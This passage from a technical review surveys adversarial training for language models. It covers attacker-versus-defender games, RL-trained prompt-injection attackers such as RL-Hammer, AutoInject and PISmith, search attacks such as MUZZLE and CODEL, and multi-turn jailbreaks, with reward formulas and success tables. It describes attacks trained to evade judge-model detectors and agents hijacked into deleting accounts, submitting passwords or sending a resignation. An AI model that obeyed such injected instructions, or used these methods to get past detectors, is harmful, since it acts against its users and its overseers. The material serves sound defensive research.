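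However, the argument treats a policy as a table with a separate entry for every possible prompt. In a neural network, training on one attack changes the replies to others, so a defender can become vulnerable to one attack while learning to resist another. The argument also lets the defender's best reply depend on whether the original request was harmful, which the defender can't see. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses it for each, and the two problems can no longer be solved separately.

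AdvGame did well in experiments, although the change in reward explains only part of the result. The table shows the percentage of prompts in each of three jailbreak collections that drew a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
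| AdvGame with an update rule like Self-RedTeam's | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Main version, attacker trained only to follow the format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Main version, judge scores each reply separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Main version, no averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The third row is the closest to a fair test of the new game, since it differs from Self-RedTeam mainly in its rewards and in using separate weights for the two sides. It improves on Self-RedTeam by a lot on WildJailbreak and by a little on the other two. The main version also has the judge compare pairs of replies and generates training text from a running average of recent weights. Without the averaging, the main version does worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three collections. Paulus and colleagues suggest that averaging stops the models from overfitting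 to recent changes. This explanation fits the two-tactic example, where the trouble came from each side responding fully to the other's latest move.

Training the attacker mattered too, but less. It roughly halved the rate on WildJailbreak compared with using an attacker that had learned only the output format, but made almost no difference on HarmBench.

The defender became more robust, but it also refused more harmless prompts. On benign WildJailbreak prompts that look harmful, compliance fell from 100% to 94.4% for Qwen, and from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model.

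Paulus and colleagues also ran new attacks directly against the trained Qwen model. PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works, succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 37.2% for Self-RedTeam. GCG, which searches for strings of tokens that are often unreadable, succeeded 25.3% of the time, about the same as the 23.4% for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language, so these results are roughly what we would expect if robustness extends mainly to attacks like those seen in training. However, only GCG uses the defender's weights, which could also contribute to the difference between the PAIR and GCG results.

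### One model or two

Self-RedTeam and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) each use a single set of weights for both attacker and defender, with a different instruction for each role. This saves computing resources, but the two roles have opposed rewards, so an update that helps one may undo some of what the other has learned.

La Malfa and colleagues measured this conflict in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger open model. They took conversations between an attacker and a defender and computed each role's *gradient*, the direction of weight change that would raise that role's reward fastest. They then compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

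When one model played both roles on 250 harmful goals, the average cosine between the two roles' updates was −0.010, an angle of about 90.6 degrees. The cosine was negative in 66% of the conversations, compared with about half expected by chance. The updates therefore do oppose each other, but only slightly. La Malfa and colleagues estimate that applying both updates to the same weights wastes 0.9% of the squared length of the combined update.

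Their controls suggest that the rewards cause the conflict. When they paired the attacker's gradient from one conversation with the defender's from another, the cosine was about +0.001. When they removed the rewards and had each role simply make its own text more probable, it rose to +0.059. The size of the conflict also depends on how training assigns credit. When they rewarded only the final verdict, the cosine was −0.057, nearly six times as large as when they also rewarded progress along the way. The verdict-only result may be the better guide to Self-RedTeam, which scores a single exchange.

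La Malfa and colleagues avoid the conflict by freezing the main model and giving each role its own *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, so an update to one role can't change the other's adapter. The measured cosine between the two adapters' gradients was −0.0001, indistinguishable from zero. The roles still influence each other through the conversations they produce, so separate weights don't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

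These measurements show that the updates conflict, but not how much the conflict weakens the finished defender. Liu and colleagues trained safer models with shared weights. They scaled the rewards separately for each role before combining the updates, and found this scaling critical to making a single model learn from opposite signals. The comparison with AdvGame doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights, because Paulus and colleagues changed the rewards and the weight sharing at the same time.

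Paulus and colleagues also object that a shared model, able to write harmful attacks when prompted, is unsafe to release as a defender. This applies less directly to prompt injection, where knowing how to write a deceptive email doesn't make an agent more likely to obey one. In their experiments, the safety-trained Llama model refused to write attacks, so they used a copy with its safety guardrails removed as the attacker. A developer using one model for both roles would have to remove the defender's guardrails too. Removing them may not be necessary, though, because Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model in both roles with its guardrails in place, and it became safer.

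## Experiments that train only the attacker

Many experiments freeze the defender $D$ and train only the attacker $A$, to make $S(A,D)$ as large as possible. Papers usually call the frozen defender the *target*. The success rate that training reaches is a lower bound on the worst case, because the best possible attacker must do at least as well. A high rate therefore shows that the target is breakable, but a low rate may only mean that the attacker learned badly. Attackers often learn badly because they have almost no successes to learn from when the target is well defended.

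### How GRPO trains an attacker

Most of these attackers learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the update rule that AgentSafeEvo applies to both sides. For each attack goal, such as making the agent transfer money, one round goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes a group of $K$ injections, often eight.
2. The training program inserts each injection into the content that the target reads, and runs the target.
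3. Injection $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the target carries out the goal, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The program computes each injection's advantage as in AgentSafeEvo, $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sigma_r$, from the group's mean reward $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$.
5. The update makes injections with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

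Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. (Programs add a tiny constant to $\sigma_r$ to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

This problem is called *sparse reward*. If an attacker succeeds 1% of the time, only about 8% of its groups of eight attempts contain a success ($1 - 0.99^8$). Groups of 32 would raise that to about 28% but require four times as many queries to the target. These figures are for single-message attacks, and attacks that take many steps succeed even less often.

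The full rule also limits how far the attacker can move. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of injection $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that wrote it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a successful injection brings no further gain once it has become 1.2 times as probable, so one lucky group can't change the attacker too much. The last term is a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker should have this penalty at all.

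### Adding an easier target

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the attacker. They used InjecAgent, a set of test cases in which the agent has only two tools, one that the user needs and one that the attacker wants it to call. With plain GRPO, the attacker reached a success rate of about 60% against an undefended Llama model. It almost never succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model fine-tuned to prefer answers that ignore injections. Training first on the easy target and then on a harder one also failed, because the attacker had overfitted to the easy one.

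However, partway through training on the easy target, a few of the attacks also happened to work on Meta-SecAlign. The method of Wen and colleagues, RL-Hammer, takes advantage of this by sending every injection to both targets throughout training. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if both targets obey,}\\ \alpha & \text{if only the robust target obeys,}\\ 1-\alpha & \text{if only the easy target obeys,}\\ 0 & \text{if neither obeys.}\end{cases}$$

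Take $\alpha = 1/2$, and suppose that of eight injections, one breaks both targets, four break only the easy one and three fail. Their advantages are about +1.89, +0.38 and −1.13, respectively. The attacker can learn from the easy target while the robust one still resists nearly everything, and an attack that breaks both gets the largest advantage as soon as it appears. When Wen and colleagues trained on the robust target alone, the reward stayed near zero throughout. When they used both targets but rewarded the attacker only for breaking both, learning was much slower and the final attacks were weaker.

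RL-Hammer also removes the penalty for diverging from the original model, since an attacker doesn't need to stay good at anything else. Even a small penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) left the attacker noticeably weaker. RL-Hammer rewards an attack only if the attacker encloses it in a fixed pair of markers, which stops the attacker from writing endless repetitive text. When the markers earned a separate reward, the attacker learned to produce them and neglected the attack.

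The table shows the percentage of 100 held-out InjecAgent cases in which the attack succeeded. The baselines are fixed prompts, the Llama attacker before training, and GCG, the token-string search that Paulus and colleagues also used. The last column gives the best result by an attacker trained only on other models.

| Target | Best baseline | Attacker trained on this target | Best attacker trained elsewhere |
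|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 21 | 98 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 98 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 92 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 72 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 92 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 83 | 36 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 77 | 38 |

The paper's text gives at least 80% on every target, but its figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are lower. The GPT-5 attacker also trained on GPT-5-mini. Still, the trained attackers easily broke several targets that had resisted every baseline. OpenAI had trained its models in this table to follow the instruction hierarchy, but that training evidently did not stop an attacker that could practise on them.

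InjecAgent is close to a worst case for the defender, because the agent makes a single decision and the attacker's tool is one of only two. On AgentDojo, where the agent has many tools and must fill in the details correctly, RL-Hammer's success rate fell to 51% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But these agents completed only 63% and 40% of the attacker's goals even when Wen and colleagues presented those goals as ordinary user requests, so the agents' limited competence explains much of the drop.

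Separate detectors did not help much either, because an attacker can also learn to evade a frozen detector. Wen and colleagues tested four detectors on RL-Hammer's attacks, and the best, a language model acting as judge, caught 85%. After they added a reward for getting past that judge, none of the four caught any attacks, and 97% of the attacks still worked.

### Comparing one failure with another

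AutoInject, the method of Chen and colleagues, makes failures informative through the comparison term in its reward. The judge model reasons about a new injection $x$ and the best one so far, $x^*$, and ends with a 1 if the new one looks better or a 0 if it doesn't. The probability it gives to the 1 becomes the comparison term:

$$r^{\text{pref}} = P(x \succ x^*).$$

If eight attempts all fail, their comparison scores may still range from 0.2 to 0.7, for example, so the advantages are no longer all zero. Because these scores are only guesses about what will work on the target, AutoInject cuts their weight from 0.8 to 0.1 once it has used half of its 260 queries. The weight on success at the attacker's goal stays at 0.7. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) helps its attacker more simply, by including the attacker's best attempt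 so far in its prompt.

AutoInject's attacker has only 1.5 billion parameters and writes at most 30 tokens, which AutoInject adds to a fixed message made to look as if it came from the user. AutoInject restarts training for each pair of user task and attack goal, so it is closer to a search for one working attack than to RL-Hammer, which trains a single attacker for many goals.

The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo pairings that each method broke. The random search used the same scoring and number of queries as AutoInject, but it randomly changed 30% of the tokens in the best suffix instead of training a model.

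| Target | Best fixed template | Random search | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6 | 34.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking only) | 5.7 | 7.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6 | 4.8 | 11.5 |

The comparison with templates favors AutoInject, because AutoInject gets 260 tries and a template doesn't. Against GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, random search recovers most of the gain. In a separate test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, an attacker that kept trying with no weight updates and no comparison model broke 90.5% of the pairings on GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 97.7% for the full method. On the more robust GPT-5-nano, removing both cut the rate from 36.6% to 17.4%. Keeping only the comparison model gave 19.4%, and keeping only the training gave 25.0%. So training matters mainly when the target is hard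 to break, and it works much better there with the comparison model.

Chen and colleagues also attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model in the same family as the one RL-Hammer broke. AutoInject succeeded on 7 of the 32 hardest pairings, while the best template succeeded on one. With so few cases, the 95% interval for AutoInject's success rate is wide, from 11% to 39%.

### Keeping the attacker from repeating itself

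Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, studied what happens after the attacker's first lucky success. The success has a large advantage, so training makes the attacker write more attempts like it. This lowers the attacker's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its choices of next token are. Soon the eight attempts in a group are nearly identical and tend to succeed or fail together. That leaves no differences to learn from, and the attacker gets stuck before it finds an attack that works widely.

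Training has to keep the attacks varied and also give enough weight to the successful ones. In the example above, the seven failures together influence the update as much as the one success, even though a success reveals a real weakness in the target, whereas a failure rules out only one of a vast number of possible wordings.

PISmith, the resulting method, responds to the loss of variety with *adaptive entropy regularisation*. The usual penalty for leaving the original model splits into two parts:

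$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Making the first part of the penalty small keeps the attacker's entropy $H(\pi)$ high, which is useful. The second part ties the attacker to the original model, which Wen and colleagues wanted to avoid. RL-Hammer drops the whole penalty, while PISmith drops only the second part. PISmith rewards entropy only when it falls below a threshold, because a constant reward would push the attacker towards random text. The weight on this reward is largest when nearly every attack fails, and shrinks as attacks start to succeed.

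*Dynamic advantage weighting* makes rare successes count for more. PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by

$$\gamma(\bar r) = 1 + (\gamma_{\max} - 1)\,\frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau} \quad \text{when } \bar r < \tau,$$

and leaves it alone once the mean reward reaches the threshold $\tau$. With $\gamma_{\max} = 5$ and, for illustration, $\tau = 0.5$, a lone success in eight gets a multiplier of 4. Its advantage rises from 2.65 to about 10.6, while each failure stays at −0.38. The multiplier does nothing for a group in which every attempt fails, so PISmith relies on varied attacks to produce the first successes.

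Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 question-answering examples, with Meta-SecAlign-8B as the target. They then tested it on 13 benchmarks, 12 of which played no part in training. The average success rates for a single attempt were:

| Attack | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Best method that rewrites each attack without training | 21 |
| Plain GRPO | 5 |
| PISmith without the entropy term | 9 |
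| RL-Hammer | 48 |
| PISmith without the success multiplier | 57 |
| PISmith | 87 |

The entropy term matters most, since the multiplier adds almost nothing without it. With ten attempts per case, PISmith succeeded in almost every case and RL-Hammer in 70%. The gap was widest on questions about long documents where the user had told the model to output only the answer. On these, PISmith succeeded in 61% of single attempts and RL-Hammer in 1%. On InjecAgent, the two performed almost equally against Meta-SecAlign-8B, at 99% and 98%, so PISmith's changes seem to help mainly on harder tasks.

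Such rankings depend on how long each attacker trains. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark with its own automated attack, first compared the methods at equal budgets, then retrained RL-Hammer and PISmith on their published schedules. Both did better against nearly every defence, and PISmith improved by a large margin. AutoDojo's own attack was still the strongest against eight defences.

### Transfer to new targets and tasks

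Wen and colleagues found that attacks learned on one model sometimes work on another. Their attacker trained against GPT-4o broke Meta-SecAlign-70B in 70% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 56%, but never broke Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker trained against Meta-SecAlign-8B broke the 70B version 99% of the time. But transfer can fail even within a model family. The attacker trained against GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5.

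Chen and colleagues trained AutoInject on GPT-5-nano, then tested the resulting suffixes on other models with the same attack goal. The suffixes succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, but only 7.9% on GPT-4.1-nano and less than 3% on two Gemini models. RL-Hammer transferred no better to any of them, but it had only 3,900 queries for training. Its original experiment would have used about 99,000 injections, based on 310 goals with eight attempts each over 40 passes.

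When the goals and tasks changed too, AutoInject's suffixes succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the agent completed only 6.7% of the user tasks, compared with 50% when nobody attacked it. The percentages are rough because the test had just eight pairings of task and goal. They suggest that a suffix can still work on new tasks but becomes much easier to notice, because the agent usually fails to do what the user asked.

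Learned attacks still work on newer models. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), learned suffixes raised the attack success rate on the DirectInject test from 40.8% to 86.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 66.3% to 92.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The paper's defence turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. With this defence, neither the text suffixes nor suffixes learned directly against images succeeded more than 3.1% of the time on DirectInject against GPT-5.4 mini and two other models.

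### What the attacker must observe

None of the three methods needs the target's weights, but all must send the target many attacks and get back whether each one worked. RL-Hammer's attacker is given only the goal when it writes an attack, and the program then checks the target's tool call and its details. Wen and colleagues note that a provider might notice so many hostile queries and ban the sender. AutoInject needs few queries for one attack, but running it on all 949 AgentDojo pairings could take almost 247,000 queries.

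AutoInject and PISmith also show the attacker the user's task, which an outsider sending an email may not know. AutoInject's main results rely on the task-utility signal, which an attacker would rarely get from a real victim but could get by practising in an environment they control. The reward still works without this signal, but it then doesn't encourage the attacker to leave the user's task intact. The transfer results better indicate what an outsider could achieve without watching the victim at all.

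### A target that never responds

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Heads of Security* that a low attack success rate can be misleading. Their defence adds learned gates that can reduce a model's attention to untrusted text. They used the RL-Hammer recipe to train a separate attacker for each of four targets, then tested every attacker on all four. The table gives success rates in per cent on held-out InjecAgent goals. GPT-OSS-20B is an open OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6-Luna is a newer closed one.

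| Attacker trained on | GPT-OSS-20B | With SecAlign | With attention gates | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95 | 27 | 5 | 1 |
| With SecAlign | 97 | 85 | 10 | 6 |
| With attention gates | 89 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 87 | 31 | 2 | 36 |

The attacker trained on the gated model had a 3% success rate against it, compared with 10% for the attacker trained on SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues think the first attacker probably had too few successes to learn from, since only 3.2% of its training attempts worked. Even the 10% rate may therefore reflect the attacker's weakness as much as the defence's strength. On the same hundred goals, an attack that used the model's weights and optimised a suffix for each goal reached 50% against the gates. The gates still helped, because this attack needed about three times as much computing as it did against the other two versions of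 GPT-OSS-20B.

Better training of the attacker can also make an unchanged target look much weaker. PISmith at first succeeded in 24% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo. After Yin and colleagues added training tasks from AgentDyn, the rate rose to 52%. The target was exactly the same model both times. (Part of AgentDojo was in the training data in both runs, so neither figure is a pure test on new tasks.)

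Even a perfect estimate of the worst case would describe only the defender before training. A 98% success rate could come from one weakness or hundreds. RL-Hammer often settled on fixed opening and closing sentences that worked for almost any goal, and since the target never learned to resist them, training didn't push the attacker to find other attacks. A defender that was also being trained might learn to block those sentences within a few updates, and the attacker would then have to find another weakness or fail.

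A strong attack doesn't necessarily make good training material. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on ordinary attack templates together with RL-Hammer's attacks, which clustered around two templates. The average success rate of fixed attacks not used in training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family of these attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A new search for attacks on the trained model still succeeded 40% of the time.

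## Attacks that take many steps, and how the attacker learns from them

An attack on InjecAgent needs only one wrong tool call, or two if the agent must fetch private data and then send it to the attacker. The resignation in the Atlas example takes more steps, because the agent has to open a new message, address it, write the letter and send it. Suppose an attack needs five actions, and the agent takes each with probability one half if it has taken the ones before. The attack then succeeds with probability $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

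If the attacker earns reward only for a complete attack, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 22% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from the other groups. An attempt that fails at the fifth action earns zero, the same as one the agent ignored from the start. Small improvements are also hard to detect, because a rewording that raises one of the five probabilities from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the overall success rate only from 3.1% to 4.4%.

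*Credit assignment* means working out which actions in a run of many steps led to its result. In *Self-Credit* (2026), which concerns ordinary agent tasks, the agent takes actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$, gives a final answer $a_T$, and receives a single reward $R \in \{0,1\}$ for that answer. Plain GRPO gives every action in the run the same advantage, so training makes bad actions in successful runs more likely and good actions in failed runs less likely.

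Papers use "multi-step" for two situations. In most indirect injections, the attacker writes a single text and the defender then takes many actions, so the attacker's main difficulty is that success is rare and comes late. In a conversation, the attacker sends several messages and reads the replies, so it also has to learn which of its messages made the attack succeed.

### One injection, many later actions

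OpenAI says it trained its Atlas attacker with reinforcement learning partly because reward is sparse and delayed. It says the attacker can steer an agent through harmful workflows lasting "tens (or even hundreds) of steps". OpenAI gives no success rates with this claim, so it shows at most that such attacks are possible.

For an attack of 100 steps to succeed half the time, the agent would have to take each step with a probability of about 99.3%. An agent might be that consistent because the steps are not independent. Once it has accepted the attacker's goal, it may pursue that goal as competently as it would pursue the user's.

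Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *MUZZLE*. They attacked web agents on simulated sites and separately counted the runs in which the agent adopted the attacker's goal and the runs in which it completed that goal. The table gives their results on a forum site, with three goals and five runs per goal for each model.

| Model running the agent | Runs in which it adopted the goal | Runs in which it completed the goal |
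|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 7 |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen always finished the injected task once they had started it. GPT-4o often went back to the user's task, especially before an irreversible action. It adopted the goal of deleting the user's account in all five runs but deleted the account in only one. The samples are small, the models are old, and none of the agents had a dedicated defence against injections. Still, the five-action example probably understates the attacker's chances against agents that rarely reconsider.

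Long procedures did cause some failures. On a code-hosting site, one of the attacker's goals was to add a webhook that would send the repository's activity to the attacker. This required filling in a long form, and GPT-4o failed to add the webhook in all five runs, although it adopted the goal in at least four.

The agent's design also affected how often it completed the attacker's goal. Agent-E has a planner that hands each step to a separate browser component and receives only a report of whether the step succeeded. If an injection takes over the browser component, the planner has no view of what that component is doing. With GPT-4o on the code-hosting site, Agent-E adopted the attacker's goal in 9 runs and completed it in 7. An agent that planned and acted in a single loop adopted the goal in 11 runs and completed it in 3.

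### Searching without training the attacker

MUZZLE finds these attacks without updating any weights. It first runs the agent on the user's task and ranks the parts of each page that the agent reads and that an outsider could edit. It also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary task to learn which steps the goal requires, then uses those steps to write the injection.

MUZZLE then puts a placeholder in the most promising part of the page, reruns the task and saves the model's input at the moment the placeholder appears. It tests candidate injections on this saved input and keeps one that diverts the agent's next step, then runs the whole attack. If the attack fails, a judge model diagnoses why. If the agent read the injection and ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites the text. If the text was cut off or never reached the agent, MUZZLE tries another part of the page. The diagnosis partly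 solves the credit assignment problem, since the reward would be zero in both cases.

Testing on a saved input takes little compute, but it shows only that the agent has started to pursue the attacker's goal. In one attack, the goal was to make an agent browsing a marketplace log in to a separate database and delete a table. The agent adopted this goal in all five runs before MUZZLE had revised anything, but the first complete attack came after two rounds of revision and the second after five.

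One successful search on the forum site took about 15 minutes, and more than a third of that time went to starting and resetting the sites. The next search starts from scratch, whereas a trained attacker could reuse what it had learned. Syros and colleagues compared MUZZLE with fixed templates but not with a trained attacker, so their results don't show which approach finds more attacks with the same resources.

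### Tree search in CODEL

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, also don't update the attacker's weights, but they train a defender on what the search finds. They are especially interested in *attack latency*, the number of steps between the point where the agent can read an injection and its first action to carry out the injected instruction.

Researchers rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand to put the harmful action after several legitimate ones, keeping the same goals and insertion points. The attack success rate rose from 6% to 21% against Meta-SecAlign, and from 8% to 54% against TSGuard, a separate model that checks the agent's steps. Long attacks are harder for the attacker to learn, but defences can also have more trouble noticing them.

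CODEL looks for such attacks by *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that tries branches of a tree and uses the results to decide where to look next. Each user task has its own tree. The top level chooses the point in the run at which the injection appears, the next level chooses a method, such as faking an error message, and the lowest level holds the actual text. Twenty handwritten attack patterns provide the first methods. Each search step then goes as follows:

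1. Starting at the top, the program moves down to the child with the highest score. It tries any unvisited child first.
2. At the node it reaches, GLM-5.2, a large language model, proposes new methods or writes the text of an injection.
3. The program inserts the text into a tool's output and runs the current defender.
4. A judge model compares the run with a clean run of the same task. It decides whether the attack succeeded and, if so, where the agent first departed from the user's task.
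5. The program adds one visit to every node on the path. If the attack succeeded, it also adds one success to each and updates their average latency.

The score of a child $v$ below a node $u$ is

$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde\Lambda_v + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}},$$

where $N$ counts visits, $N_v^{\text{succ}}$ counts successes, and $\tilde\Lambda_v$ is the average latency of the successful attacks as a fraction of the run's length. The first term favors attacks that work often and late, and the second favors branches that the search has rarely tried. Yang and colleagues set $C = 1.414$. For illustration, take three methods with 20 visits between them:

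| Method | Visits | Successes | Average latency | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works often, at once | 8 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Works less often, but late | 8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Has not worked yet | 4 | 0 | – | 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The search tries the third method next, although it has never worked. CODEL tests only 15 attacks per task in each round, for at most 12 rounds, so the second term stays large and the search remains broad. Because of the first term, an injection that works immediately scores little or nothing, even if it works every time. The search therefore rarely returns to blunt attacks, and a defender could stay vulnerable to them.

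When Yang and colleagues froze the defender and let only the search continue, the attack success rate rose from 27% to 66%, so search can make attacks much stronger without changing the attacker's weights. Looking for late attacks helped the search find more that worked, since the success rate levelled off at 51% when latency was left out of the score. A whole training run needed about 2,000 calls to GLM-5.2, which cost around $20.

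With Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, training on these attacks cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 36% to 4%, and task utility under attack rose from 43% to 83%. The tests used tasks that were not used in training.

### An attacker that sends several messages

*Learning to Attack and Defend* trains an attacker to hold a conversation with its target. The attacker tries to make the target comply with harmful requests, such as a request for instructions for identity theft, so the paper tests jailbreaks, not prompt injection. The attacker first learns to succeed with a single message. It then trains on conversations of up to three messages, reading each reply before writing its next message.

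A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 1 by how far it serves the harmful goal, and the message that drew the reply becomes a separate training example with that score. The attacker can therefore learn from a message that nearly worked. But a harmless opening that prepares for a later request usually draws a harmless reply, so it scores close to 0 even if the attack depended on it. *MJ* (2026) addresses this by combining credit for each message's immediate reply with credit for later replies. If three replies score 0, 0.1 and 0.9, the opening message gets some credit for the third. A pointless opening in its place would get the same credit, so the attacker still has to compare many conversations to learn which openings help.

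*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) explains that most methods for crediting single steps rely on a known answer, the state of a tool or measurable progress, none of which a jailbreak provides. Steps should be easier to credit in prompt injection, because a program can check whether the agent has opened a message or addressed it to the chief executive. A developer could give the attacker a fifth of the reward for each of the five actions. The attacker might then learn to make the agent draft resignations without sending them, so the last action would probably need a larger reward than the others.

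*Learning to Attack and Defend* also adds *auxiliary rewards*, which are based on the attacker's own writing. One rewards messages that stay true to the goal, follow the assigned strategy and read coherently, so the attacker can learn even when every attack fails. Another, for attackers that reason before writing, penalises reasoning in which they persuade themselves not to do the task. If these rewards were simply added together, the one that varied most would dominate, so the program computes a separate advantage for each reward before combining them. This method is called GDPO, and CODEL also uses it.

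The table shows the percentage of HarmBench goals on which the attackers got a harmful answer from GPT-4.1.

| Attacker | One message | Up to five messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 33.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 79.5 | 91.0 |

Training helps a lot in both settings. The gain from allowing five messages instead of one is harder to interpret, because longer conversations also give the attacker more chances and helped the untrained models too. SEMA, an earlier method whose attacker writes all its messages in advance, reached 84.5% with the same 14B model. On AdvBench, the source of both methods' training goals, SEMA did slightly better, with 92.5% to 90.0%. Letting the attacker read the replies may therefore help mainly with unfamiliar goals. No experiment removed the separate score for each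 message, so its contribution is unknown.

The defenders in the paper trained only against single-message attacks. Starting the attacker from scratch instead of from its earlier training raised the defender's average failure rate from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench and from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak. The paper attributes this to the untrained attacker being so weak that the defender nearly always wins and has little to learn from. Switching between training the attacker and the defender after every step, instead of every ten, raised the rates less, to 6.0% and 22.9%. Each average comes from only three training runs, and the WildJailbreak results with the from-scratch attacker varied widely (a standard deviation of 16.9 points), so the size of that effect is uncertain.

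### Which of the defender's actions to penalise

Credit assignment is a problem for the defender too. Suppose the Atlas agent reads the malicious email at step 4, checks the user's calendar at steps 5 and 6, starts a letter to the chief executive at step 7 and sends it at step 9. The first mistake is step 7, but a penalty for the whole run would discourage all nine steps, including reading email and checking the calendar, which the user needed.

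CODEL's judge identifies this step as the first action that only the injection can explain. In at least 90% of cases, the judge agreed with human labels on whether the attack had succeeded. For the choice of step, Yang and colleagues report only that it was always feasible, which is a weaker check than agreement with human labels.

In the first round, CODEL turns hijacked runs into corrected examples. It keeps the actions from before the run went wrong, inserts a response that rejects the injection and makes the next legitimate tool call, and then adds the rest of a clean run. Later rounds use reinforcement learning on single steps. CODEL replays a run up to the injection and samples eight possible next steps. By default, a quarter of the training cases are *clean prefixes*, beginnings of runs with no injection, so that the defender also trains on ordinary work.

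Each sampled step gets two main scores. The safety score is +2 if the step resists the injection, −8 if it obeys and −0.5 if the judge can't determine which. The progress score is +1.2 if the step advances the user's task, −0.15 if it makes no difference and −2.5 if it wastes the turn. Yang and colleagues calculate from these scores that the defender should stop once its estimated probability of an attack exceeds 27%. However, GDPO rescales each score within its group of eight steps. If some steps resist and the rest obey, the advantages are the same whether the penalty for obeying is 8 points or 5, so the 27% threshold probably doesn't describe what the defender learns.

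Sampling at the injection also works poorly for late attacks. In the example, the right action after reading the email is to check the calendar, and an agent that will later resign also does this. All eight samples could then earn full marks for safety, and the defender would learn nothing about step 7. CODEL gives extra weight to late attacks, but multiplying an advantage of zero by a larger weight still gives zero. However, removing this weight raised the attack success rate from 4.2% to 7.6%, so in practice the samples in some groups must differ in useful ways.

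The replayed history ends at the injection, so the defender also never practises turning back after it has started to obey. Turning back can prevent real harm, as GPT-4o's behaviour in MUZZLE suggests, but it is hard to score. If only the final outcome counts, an agent that drafts the resignation and then deletes it gets the same score as one that never started, and training reinforces the drafting. If any departure from the task scores zero, an agent that has already gone wrong cannot improve its score by stopping.

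Scoring each step separately avoids both problems, since the agent can lose reward for starting the letter and earn some for abandoning it. The score for recovery should also depend on what the agent has already done. Deleting an unsent draft undoes the mistake. But in four of MUZZLE's five runs with a fake login page, GPT-4o submitted the user's password, and returning to the user's task afterwards would not have undone that.

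## Experiments that compare trained opponents with fixed attack collections

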